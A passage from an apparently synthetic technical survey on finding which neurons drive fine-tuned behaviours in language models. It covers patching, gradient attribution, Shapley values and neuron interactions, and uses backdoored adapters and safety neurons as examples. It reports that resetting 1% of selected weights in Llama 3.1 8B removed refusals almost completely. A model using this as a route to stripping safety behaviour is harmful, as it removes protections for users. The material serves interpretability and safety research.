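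A neuron's influence can be measured on a single token or on a whole generated response. Measuring a single token takes little compute and is precise if that token distinguishes the behaviour. The fixed response in the running example opens with "I", which could also open a polite refusal, so a metric based on the first token alone might miss the difference. Behaviours such as giving safe advice have no characteristic token, so the model has to write out its response under the intervention, and a person or an automated grader has to score it.

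A large influence, on any scale, may just mean that the neuron supports the model's general performance. Kadir and colleagues corrected for this by also measuring the effect of ablating each head on control tasks, then subtracting the average of those effects from the effect on the retrieval task. They kept only heads with a positive result. One can do the same for an adapter neuron by using prompts with the harmless tag as the control and measuring the quality of the normal answer.

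### Patching a whole generation

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, developed dynamic activation patching for behaviours that span many tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on example conversations, then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, here the less harmful one. Both stages used the (IA)³ adapter, which multiplies activations by trained scaling factors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. (IA)³ has no hidden vector, so the neurons in this work are the base model's MLP neurons.

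The researchers chose candidates by activation change. They ran the models from before and after safety training on the same text and computed, for each neuron, the root mean square of the difference between its two activations. To test the candidates with the highest scores, they repeated three steps:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
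2. Run the other model on the same text, with the stored values in place of its own for those neurons.
3. Take the next token from this patched run, append it to the text and start again.

The two models therefore always process the same text, including everything the patched model has already generated. Each new token takes two runs instead of one.

They patched the top 20,000 neurons in each model and had a separately trained cost model score the responses to 200 harmful questions, with lower scores meaning safer responses. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the two models' scores patching closed.

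| Model | Neurons patched | Before safety training | Patched | After safety training | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering over 90% of the safety performance. However, the cost score has no natural zero, and the result for Gemma is somewhat weaker when measured by distance. Patching the same neurons in the original pretrained models closed 63% to 67% of the distance. On three other sets of harmful prompts, patching the fine-tuned models closed 67% to 104% of the distance.

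Patching random neurons, drawn in the same numbers from each layer, had no effect. This rules out the idea that any 20,000 neurons would have the same effect as the chosen ones, but the test is weaker than it appears because patching changed the random neurons much less. Patching replaces one model's activation with the other's, so it does almost nothing to a neuron whose activation is similar in both models, as most are. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 neurons had a score above 0.1.

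The stored activations also come from a model in which every scaling factor is active. A patched neuron may therefore pass on a signal from an earlier layer, so the experiment shows that these neurons can carry the safety behaviour, but not that fine-tuning acted on them directly. The experiment measured the combined influence of 20,000 neurons rather than the influence of each one.

A further experiment shows that a neuron's measured influence depends heavily on the replacement value. Chen and colleagues trained one version of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons on both the safety and helpfulness lists. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe one made its responses more helpful and less safe in all three models. Copying in the other direction had the reverse effect. The same neurons can therefore push a model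 either way, so the term "safety neurons" describes them together with a particular pattern of activity.

### Patching the components of a LoRA model

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, intervened on Qwen2.5-0.5B with rank-8 LoRA on the attention query, key and value projections. They trained it separately on four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. Their subtitle mentions path patching, which usually means replacing a signal along one route between components while leaving the other routes unchanged, but they computed their scores by replacing or ablating whole components. They ranked MLP and attention blocks, projections and layers, not individual neurons.

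A component's score is the absolute change in the probability of the adapted model's most likely token. By this measure, the MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and the attention blocks for 41.6%, although the adapters were all in attention. Zuo and colleagues explain that the adapters change what attention writes into the residual stream, and later MLPs process the change.

A comparison in the paper's appendix casts doubt on how much of this result is due to the adapter. With no LoRA in the model, the MLP share was 56% to 60% on the three datasets compared. Ablating a block removes all of its computation, including what it contributes to the base model. The metric adds to the problem because it uses the most likely token, which may be unrelated to what the adapter learned.

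The appendix also describes a better intervention, which removes only the adapter's effect on a block's output. The researchers ran the model with the adapter off, stored the output of one block, and substituted it into the run with the adapter on. The MLP share was then 62% to 64%, 4 to 6 percentage points above the reference without LoRA. This result supports their explanation, but the adapter's own effect on the split is far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

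The layer rankings have the same weakness. Scores measured on the base model, before any adapter was added, correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with scores from the adapted models. Zuo and colleagues welcome this because they want to choose which layers to adapt before training. But it also means that the scores mostly reflect how sensitive the base model is to losing each layer, which makes them less useful for locating what an adapter learned.

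Their clearest evidence on location comes from switching off the LoRA update on one projection at a time. The value projection, which determines what content attention moves between positions, accounted for about 46% of the summed effect, and the query and key projections for about 27% each. This intervention leaves the frozen weights intact and does not depend on how the update is factorised. However, the effect is measured by absolute changes in the top token's probability, so it is only a loose measure of any particular behaviour.

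### Why activity is a poor substitute

Intervening on every neuron in an adapter with 11,648 neurons would take about 2.3 million reruns for 200 prompts. Gradient estimates take less compute, and skipping the intervention and ranking neurons by how much their activations change takes even less.

The safety-neuron experiments offer some support for this shortcut. When Chen and colleagues patched successive groups of 20,000 neurons further down their list, the effect on safety quickly faded. But this is partly built into the method, because neurons further down the list have smaller activation changes, so patching them alters the model's activations less. The experiments also don't establish that zeroing the neurons would give the same order, or that the order within the top 20,000 is right.

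Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, used the shortcut on a small scale. He fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1b-it with rank-8 LoRA on questions and answers about boiling water reactors. He compared average activations in the last MLP layer before and after fine-tuning and picked the six output coordinates that had changed most. These coordinates go straight into the residual stream and are not adapter neurons.

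Fine-tuning had raised the model's average BLEU score, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer, from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing all six coordinates lowered it to 0.139, so the six largest changes in the layer accounted for about 9% of the gain. Only two of the six produced a statistically significant drop when silenced individually. Silencing one of the others had no effect, and silencing another raised the score slightly to 0.152.

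Lee interprets this as evidence for a circuit of cooperating neurons, and uses individual answers to assign specific roles to several of them, such as representing procedural logic. The experiment is too weak to support these conclusions. It has no random coordinates for comparison, so it is unclear whether zeroing six of those would have done less damage. Setting a coordinate to zero also removes whatever it contributed before fine-tuning, so patching in its base-model value would have tested the change more directly. The results do show that a coordinate whose activation changes greatly can have little or no measurable influence.

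Kadir and colleagues made a more direct comparison by ranking the same neurons in two ways in five recent Qwen and Gemma models without adapters. Each neuron was one coordinate of an attention head's output. For the causal ranking, they set the neuron to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer's first token fell. For the correlational ranking, they sorted each neuron's activations into eight bands and calculated the information gain, which is how much knowing the band reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt asks for network information.

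| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neurons |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neurons |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neurons |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads |

The top neurons matched in only one of the five models. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron with the largest causal effect was a poor indicator of prompt type. A detector based on it scored 0.665 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), about the same as detectors based on random neurons from the same head.

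This is stronger evidence than the reactor experiment, because both rankings cover the same units and one of them involves an intervention. But Kadir and colleagues compared only the top neuron of each ranking, with one run per model. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the two methods could rank different ones first and still agree on most of the rest. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the information gain used activations at the final position only, whereas the ablation covered every position.

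Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied coordinates of word representations in multilingual BERT. They found that the coordinates that reveal a grammatical property, such as number or tense, only partly overlap with those the model uses for it. The simplest ranking, by the difference in average activation between labels, identified the used coordinates better than two rankings derived from trained classifiers. Activation differences are thus a reasonable way to shortlist neurons for intervention, though they can miss neurons with small activations but large output weights.

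## How can thousands of neurons be scored without intervening on each?

Measuring every neuron directly requires rerunning the model once per neuron for each prompt, which takes millions of reruns for a large adapter. Measuring each token position separately takes even more. For example, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

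Attribution methods replace most of these reruns with an estimate based on gradients. The gradient of the metric with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the metric changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives this rate for every neuron.

### Attribution patching

Keep the prompt fixed and treat the metric as a function m(a) of one neuron's activation, with everything after that neuron computed afresh. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this function by its tangent at the intact activation a. For a replacement value a′,

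m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) × m′(a)

where m′(a) is the gradient. Rearranging gives an estimate of the neuron's influence:

m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) × m′(a)

This estimate is called attribution patching. According to Kramár and colleagues, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass per contrastive pair, so 200 pairs take 400 forward and 200 backward passes however many neurons there are. Setting a′ to 0 estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron. The score is then the activation times the gradient, and the second prompt is unnecessary.

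By the chain rule, the gradient of the metric with respect to a LoRA neuron's activation is (α/r) Bⱼ · g, where Bⱼ is the neuron's writing weights and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the adapted matrix's output. The score is therefore large only if the neuron's activation differs between the two prompts and the metric is sensitive to the direction in which the neuron writes. A neuron that detects the trigger tag but writes in a direction that barely affects the metric scores close to zero.

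Rescaling a neuron does not affect this score, because doubling the activation halves the gradient. In that respect, the score is better than the rankings by gradient size that Kim criticised. But mixing the neurons of an ordinary LoRA changes their individual scores, and only the sum over all neurons of a matrix stays the same.

### Where the tangent misleads

The estimate fails when the metric's curve bends between a and a′. Suppose the metric is the probability of the backdoor response and depends on one neuron through the logistic function, m(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). At a = 6, the probability is 0.998. Zeroing the neuron, to a′ = 0, lowers it to 0.5, so the true effect is about 0.50. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so the estimate is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015.

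The estimate can also be too large. If the curve were steepest at 6 instead of 0, the gradient there would be 0.25 and the estimate would be 1.5, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

When the model's output saturates on a prompt, the scores of all neurons on that prompt shrink by the same factor. The neurons keep the same ranking on that prompt, but the prompts with the most reliable backdoor response get the least weight in the average. If the scores are computed from a logit difference instead, which equals a in the example, the estimated effect of 6 is exact.

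Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid, and it changes how neurons rank. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change in its query or key (the two vectors that determine the weights) barely affects it, though replacing one of them may have a large effect. Kramár and colleagues found that gradient-based scores missed many such units in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their correction recomputes the attention weights with the replaced query or key and uses gradients only from there on. This adds less compute than two forward passes. The correction is relevant to LoRA adapters on the query and key projections because their neurons write into these vectors.

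The gradient estimate can also miss a neuron when its direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, nearly cancels its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute scores. In one test on Pythia's MLP neurons, this recovered three neurons that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total.

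### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over a path from the replacement value to the intact value. For one neuron,

(a − a′) × (average of m′ between a′ and a) = m(a) − m(a′)

This is an exact equality, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice one averages over a few points, and both their number and their position affect the result. For the logistic example:

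| Gradients taken at | Estimated effect of zeroing |
|---|---|
| 6 only | 0.015 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.6, 1.2, … 5.4 (ten points) | 0.57 |
| 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, … 6 (ten points) | 0.42 |
| True effect | 0.50 |

Three points at the midpoints of equal intervals are enough here, while ten points at the starts or ends of intervals give an error of about 15%. Researchers use both ten-point schemes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start at the replacement value and stop one step short of the intact value. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, start one step later and end at the intact value.

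Choosing a path is more complicated when there are many neurons to score. Marks and colleagues move the activations in steps and leave the prompt unchanged. Neurons that do not feed into one another can be scored in the same passes, but different layers need separate passes, so the number of passes grows with the number of steps times the number of layers. For an adapter on 26 layers, ten steps require at least 260 backward passes per pair instead of one. Neurons scored in the same passes also move together, so their scores add up to the effect of overwriting the whole group. A single neuron's score equals the effect of overwriting it alone only if the neurons do not interact.

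A path that blends the embeddings of the two prompts takes less compute, because the same ten passes can be used for every layer. Along this path, a neuron's activation may change quickly in some steps and hardly at all in others. The exact version, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation during that step. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that a common shortcut, multiplying the average gradient by the total change, is accurate only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate.

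Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with the exact effects of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much more accurate. If the number of passes is limited, the extra passes that integrated gradients needs are best used on early layers.

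### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. It divides the metric among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and so on back to the input, keeping the total constant. Arora, Wu and colleagues use a version called RelP, which computes the shares by changing how the backward pass handles certain operations and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

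- SiLU(x) is x times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- RelP treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant.
- RelP also treats the attention weights as constants.
- Where two computed numbers multiply each other, as in a gated MLP, RelP halves the gradient.

The first rule helps where SiLU is flat. Near x = −1.28, setting x to zero would raise SiLU from −0.28 to 0, but the ordinary estimate is no change because the gradient there is zero. With SiLU's sigmoid factor fixed at its current value of 0.22, x's estimated contribution is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is correct. Halving prevents double counting when two numbers are multiplied. If they are 2 and 3, activation times gradient gives each a score of 6, so the scores add up to twice the product. Halving gives each a score of 3, for the correct total of 6.

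These rules conserve the total, but a neuron's share may still differ from the effect of intervening on it. They also hold the attention weights fixed, which leaves out any effect a neuron has by redirecting attention. LoRA neurons on the query and key projections act only by redirecting attention, so they would all score zero. The attention correction of Kramár and colleagues works better for these neurons.

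### Tracing a behaviour to MLP neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model without an adapter. They studied subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The prompts came in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and the metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms. For each of four sentence patterns, they scored the units on 300 pairs and kept the k highest-scoring ones. They then ran two tests on 40 new pairs. In the first, they fixed all other units of the same kind at their means and measured how much of the logit difference remained. In the second, they fixed the chosen units instead, which should make the logit difference disappear. These are graded versions of the tests for sufficient and necessary sets.

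The choice of unit made the largest difference. Ranking the MLP's hidden neurons gave sets about 100 times smaller than ranking the coordinates of its output. The researchers suggest this is because each hidden neuron has its own nonlinearity, which gives those coordinates a special status. Bottleneck adapters have better-defined neurons than ordinary LoRA for the same reason. In earlier work on Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 output coordinates to explain half of the model's performance on this task, but fewer than 100 sparse-autoencoder features to explain most of it.

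Scoring neurons with RelP closed the rest of the gap. About 200 hidden neurons then passed both tests almost perfectly, and the researchers conclude that roughly 100 are enough to control the behaviour. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

These numbers come from a choice between two words in simple sentences, which is much narrower than most fine-tuned behaviours. The researchers also counted a neuron separately at each token position and left the attention heads intact. RelP's advantage seems to depend on the kind of unit being scored. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where methods rank connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and the plain first-order estimate both had an average error of 0.08. The two integrated-gradient variants had errors of 0.10 and 0.16, and a random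 ranking had an error of 0.74.

The same researchers also intervened on one high-scoring neuron. They asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The neuron was in layer 23, and its automatically generated description mentioned state capitals. Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the name of the state on most of the questions.

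### Subtracting what two cases share

Attribution patching is already contrastive when the replacement value comes from a paired prompt. If a neuron has the same activation on both prompts, a − a′ is zero, so its score is zero however sensitive the metric is to that neuron. Using a logit difference as the metric adds a contrast between output tokens, because a neuron that raises both tokens' logits equally doesn't change the difference.

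Some fine-tuned behaviours have no trigger or characteristic token, and the same prompt can produce a bad answer on one attempt and a good one on the next. In that case, one can compare good and bad completions of the same prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI with a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had also become harmful on unrelated subjects. They scored features of a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer, rather than adapter or base-model neurons. The autoencoders they use typically have about 2 million features.

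For a completion C, the score of a feature is

average over prompt tokens of (gradient of log P(C) along the feature) × (activation − mean activation)

where log P(C) is the log-probability of the completion, and both the gradient and the activations are measured along the feature's direction in the model. This estimates the effect of mean ablation. The researchers then subtracted the score for a completion C′ without the behaviour. The model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are identical in both cases and only the gradients differ. The subtraction is therefore equivalent to using log P(C) − log P(C′) as the metric. Anything that makes both completions more likely, such as fluent English, cancels out.

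Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over 35 pairs of harmful and harmless completions and took the 100 features with the highest scores. To check these features, they suppressed each one individually in the harmful model, amplified it in a separate model that behaved well, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. They repeated this with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour in either direction, and the average change was larger. They found the same result using 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

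This is good evidence that attribution produces a better shortlist than activation differences. It is weaker evidence about which features caused the original completions, because steering shows that a feature can produce the behaviour when artificially amplified, whereas the score estimates how much the feature's actual activity contributed. A high score also doesn't show that a feature is specific to one behaviour. The same feature, which the researchers associate with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it also had the largest effect, raising harmful answers by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%.

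### Learning the ranking by optimisation

Gradient scores rate each unit by itself, but the highest-scoring units need not work well as a set. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by training them directly on how well sets perform. Every unit starts with a score of 0, and each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a contrastive pair and a random budget k, which can be anything from one unit to all but one.
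2. Convert the scores s into weights between 0 and 1 with the logistic function of s + c, choosing c so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit set to a blend. A weight of 1 keeps the value the unit computes in this run, and a weight of 0 replaces it with its value on the other prompt.
4. Measure how much of the behaviour is lost and adjust the scores by gradient descent to reduce the loss. The model's own weights stay frozen.

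A unit with a higher score has a higher weight at every budget. The set for a smaller k is therefore contained in the set for any larger k, and a single training run ranks the units for every k. The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the first step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, a variant of integrated-gradients scores that puts more weight on the middle of the integration path. Later steps also depend on which other units the current ranking keeps or replaces.

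On the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6 for connections between components, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is roughly the share of the logit difference that a set preserves, averaged over all set sizes. Sets that exactly reproduced the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the chosen sets exaggerate the behaviour, which can happen when they leave out components that suppress it, so the higher score is not obviously an improvement for locating a behaviour.

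The researchers acknowledge that the measure is unbounded and favours large sets, so they added a second one, compactness, which counts how often the right answer still scores above the wrong one and gives small sets more weight. Compared with integrated gradients, their method did better on some kinds of unit and slightly worse on others. Drawing small budgets more often in training put it ahead on compactness but somewhat worsened its result on the first measure. In this second set of experiments, which included the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, each ranking took 5,000 training steps.

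The most relevant experiment for fine-tuning studied refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. It ranked pieces of weight matrices, each a vector as wide as the residual stream, such as the reading or writing weights of one MLP neuron. It blended the model's weights from before and after instruction tuning. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and because its verdict on generated text has no usable gradient, the researchers trained the scores by reinforcement learning. They then reset the 1% of weights that the ranking selected to their base-model values. The comparison method was expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that samples points on the path at random.

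| Version of the model | Compliance with harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| 1% restored, Matryoshka ranking | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 |
| 1% restored, expected gradients | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 |

The learned ranking removed refusals almost completely and did little damage to other abilities, while the gradient ranking removed fewer refusals and badly damaged instruction following. The comparison is fair because both rankings cover the same units and were tested at the same size. The edited model scored higher on harmful compliance than the base model did with a suitable prompt (52.7), so the edit did more than restore the base model's behaviour, though part of the difference may be that the judge gives higher scores to well-written answers.

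Nobody ranked adapter neurons in this experiment, but the idea carries over, with a blend between each neuron's trained output and zero.

### From scores to candidates

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, which means scoring all the units and then actually patching them one at a time, starting with the highest score. Scoring a neuron too high only wastes an intervention, but scoring it too low is more serious because the neuron is never tested.

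To see how often this happens, they measured how many forward passes various methods needed to find and confirm the units with the largest true effects. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and no adapters, and the units included MLP neurons. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative, including patching random subsets and patching whole blocks before looking inside the promising ones. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differed between prompts. Most of these tests used a single pair of prompts, because measuring the true effects takes so much compute.

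Patching random subsets of neurons is also a way to check for neurons the scores missed. After setting aside the highest-scoring neurons, one patches random subsets of the rest and compares the effects of subsets that contain a given neuron with those of subsets that don't. If the neurons' effects are roughly additive, this comparison gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the scores could have missed.

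For an adapter with 11,648 neurons and 200 contrastive pairs, scoring takes 600 passes and testing the top 100 neurons takes another 20,000. The total is less than 1% of the passes needed to test every neuron. The tests should use different prompts from the scoring, because with thousands of noisy scores, some neurons will rank near the top by chance.

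## What happens to the scores when neurons act together or replace one another?

Each score measures one neuron's influence while the rest of the model runs as usual. Adding the scores gives the effect of removing several neurons only if each neuron has the same effect whether or not the others are present.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and the behaviour metric is the larger of the two activations. Zeroing either neuron leaves the metric at 1, so each has an influence of 0. Zeroing both lowers the metric to 0. Anyone ranking neurons by single ablations would discard both, although together they account for the whole behaviour. If the metric is the smaller of the two activations instead, zeroing either neuron lowers it from 1 to 0, and zeroing both lowers it no further. Each neuron then has an influence of 1, and the sum of 2 overstates their joint effect of 1.

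In a backdoored adapter, the maximum might arise when two neurons both detect the trigger tag and write the same signal, but later layers need only one copy. The minimum might arise when one neuron writes the signal and another reads it and passes it on.

The *pairwise interaction* measures the departure from simple addition:

I(i, j) = effect of ablating i and j together − effect of ablating i − effect of ablating j

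| Metric | Effect of neuron 1 | Effect of neuron 2 | Effect of both | I(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Gradient scores also fail to account for neurons that can replace one another. If two neurons have activations of 1 and 0.9 and the metric is their maximum, activation times gradient gives the larger neuron a score of 1 and the smaller one a score of 0. Yet zeroing the larger neuron lowers the metric by only 0.1, because the smaller one then sets the maximum.

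The scores also depend on the direction of the test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares removing components from a run that shows the behaviour with adding them to a run that doesn't. With the maximum, adding either neuron alone raises the metric from 0 to 1, so addition detects both neurons, while removing them one at a time detects neither. With the minimum, the results are reversed.

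A search that tests components in sequence can find only half of a mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a case where two components must both be present to have an effect. Restoring the first changes nothing, so the search excludes it from the result but leaves it on. Restoring the second then has a large effect, so the search returns only the second. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have returned only the first.

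### Interactions in whole models

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ran the test in both directions on the attention heads of several language models without adapters. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the paired prompts differed by one word. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the comparison prompt used different names without repeating any, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

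The researchers prove a bound that explains this pattern. The interaction between a component and the rest of the model is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the rest of the model's contribution changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. Contrastive pairs that differ only in the trigger tag should therefore produce smaller interactions than loosely matched pairs.

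With more than two components, there are also interactions among triples and larger groups:

joint effect = sum of single effects + sum of pairwise interactions + sum of interactions among three or more

Twelve neurons have 66 pairwise interactions and 4,083 interactions of all sizes, so a whole adapter has too many to list. Interactions can also be large enough that removing more components does less damage. On the name task, ablating the 26 heads of a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped when the circuit was present but pushed the model toward the wrong name when it was absent.

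### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each neuron one score that takes every combination into account. Start with all the neurons off, switch them on one at a time in some order, and record how much the metric rises when neuron i comes on. The average over all possible orders is the neuron's Shapley value:

φᵢ = average over orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

Here V is the metric and S is the set of neurons that came on before i.

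Two neurons can come on in only two orders. For the maximum, the first neuron raises the metric by 1 and the second adds nothing. For the minimum, the first adds nothing and the second raises the metric by 1. Each neuron comes first in one of the two orders, so in both cases each neuron's score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) choose this measure because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the total performance. A neuron that never changes performance gets 0. Two neurons interchangeable in every combination get the same score. If the metric is a sum of two metrics, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

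The number of orders grows much too fast to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average by sampling:

1. Draw a random order and remove the neurons in that order, recording how much performance each removal costs.
2. Stop measuring once performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining neurons as contributing 0 for that order. This is called truncation.
3. Keep a running average for each neuron, with a confidence interval around it.
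4. In later orders, measure only the neurons whose interval straddles the current k-th largest value, because only these could still be on either side of the top-k boundary.
5. Stop when no such neurons are left.

The rule in step 4 comes from research on multi-armed bandits, which are problems of choosing which of many uncertain options to sample next. On a small image classifier, the rule cut the number of samples about tenfold, and truncation saved about another factor of ten.

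They treated the filters of image-recognition networks as units and removed them by mean ablation. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the 10 with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. This shows that the Shapley ranking finds filters the network depends on, but not how much better that ranking is than one based on single ablations.

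Networks that learn tasks in sequence tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. To reduce this, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, used the same estimator to score filters. After each task, they froze the filters with the highest Shapley values and let only the others change. On the image collection ImageNet-1k, this beat other methods that store no old data. *ShapLoRA* (2026) scores LoRA's ranks, which correspond to adapter neurons, to decide how many each module should have. It judges a rank in different combinations, as the Shapley method does, but doesn't compute true Shapley values because that would take too long.

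Shapley values hide differences that matter for locating a behaviour. The maximum, the minimum and the average all give both neurons 0.5, but removing the behaviour requires ablating both neurons under the maximum and either one under the minimum. Under the average, ablating one removes half of the behaviour. For two neurons, the Shapley value is the single effect plus I/2, so it combines two numbers that a researcher needs separately.

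### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests every subset for groups of MLP neurons in four base models with no adapter. The company Goodfire had demonstrated that removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In response, Yavuz investigated how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

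In a first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin (the logit difference between the right and wrong options) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each neuron alone, and no pair interacted beyond the threshold. Zeroing the group also had much the same effect on rephrased questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because they were nearly constant across questions. The neurons evidently supplied something the model needed to answer in this format, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. A group of neurons can therefore have a larger effect than random neurons, act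 additively and have similar effects on new prompts without carrying the information a researcher is looking for.

The other experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons, only at the last token, from the simpler question about the main character into the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate answer.

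| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Fit of a scaled sum of single effects (R²; 1 is perfect) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Pairs with an interaction above the threshold | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

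Flipping an answer rarely required the full group. For 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from *minimal sets*, which are subsets that flip the answer but contain no smaller subset that also flips it.

Many alternative sets of neurons exist even though few pairs interact strongly, because an answer flips once the margin crosses a threshold. If the margin is 3 and each of four neurons lowers it by 2, any two of them flip the answer. The four therefore contain two disjoint pairs that each suffice, even though every interaction in the logits is 0. Consistent with this, 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original margin below 4 had disjoint alternatives, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is only suggestive.

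The groups transferred well to rephrasings of the same question. Ranking the subsets by effect gave nearly the same order as with the original wording, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other questions, the same neurons typically shifted the margin by 9% to 18% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% on the question they came from.

These results probably understate redundancy. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons by their individual effects and by gradient estimates, both of which can miss a pair that behaves like the maximum of its two neurons. The models were also small, and measurement noise of up to half a logit could have hidden weaker interactions.

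### Self-repair

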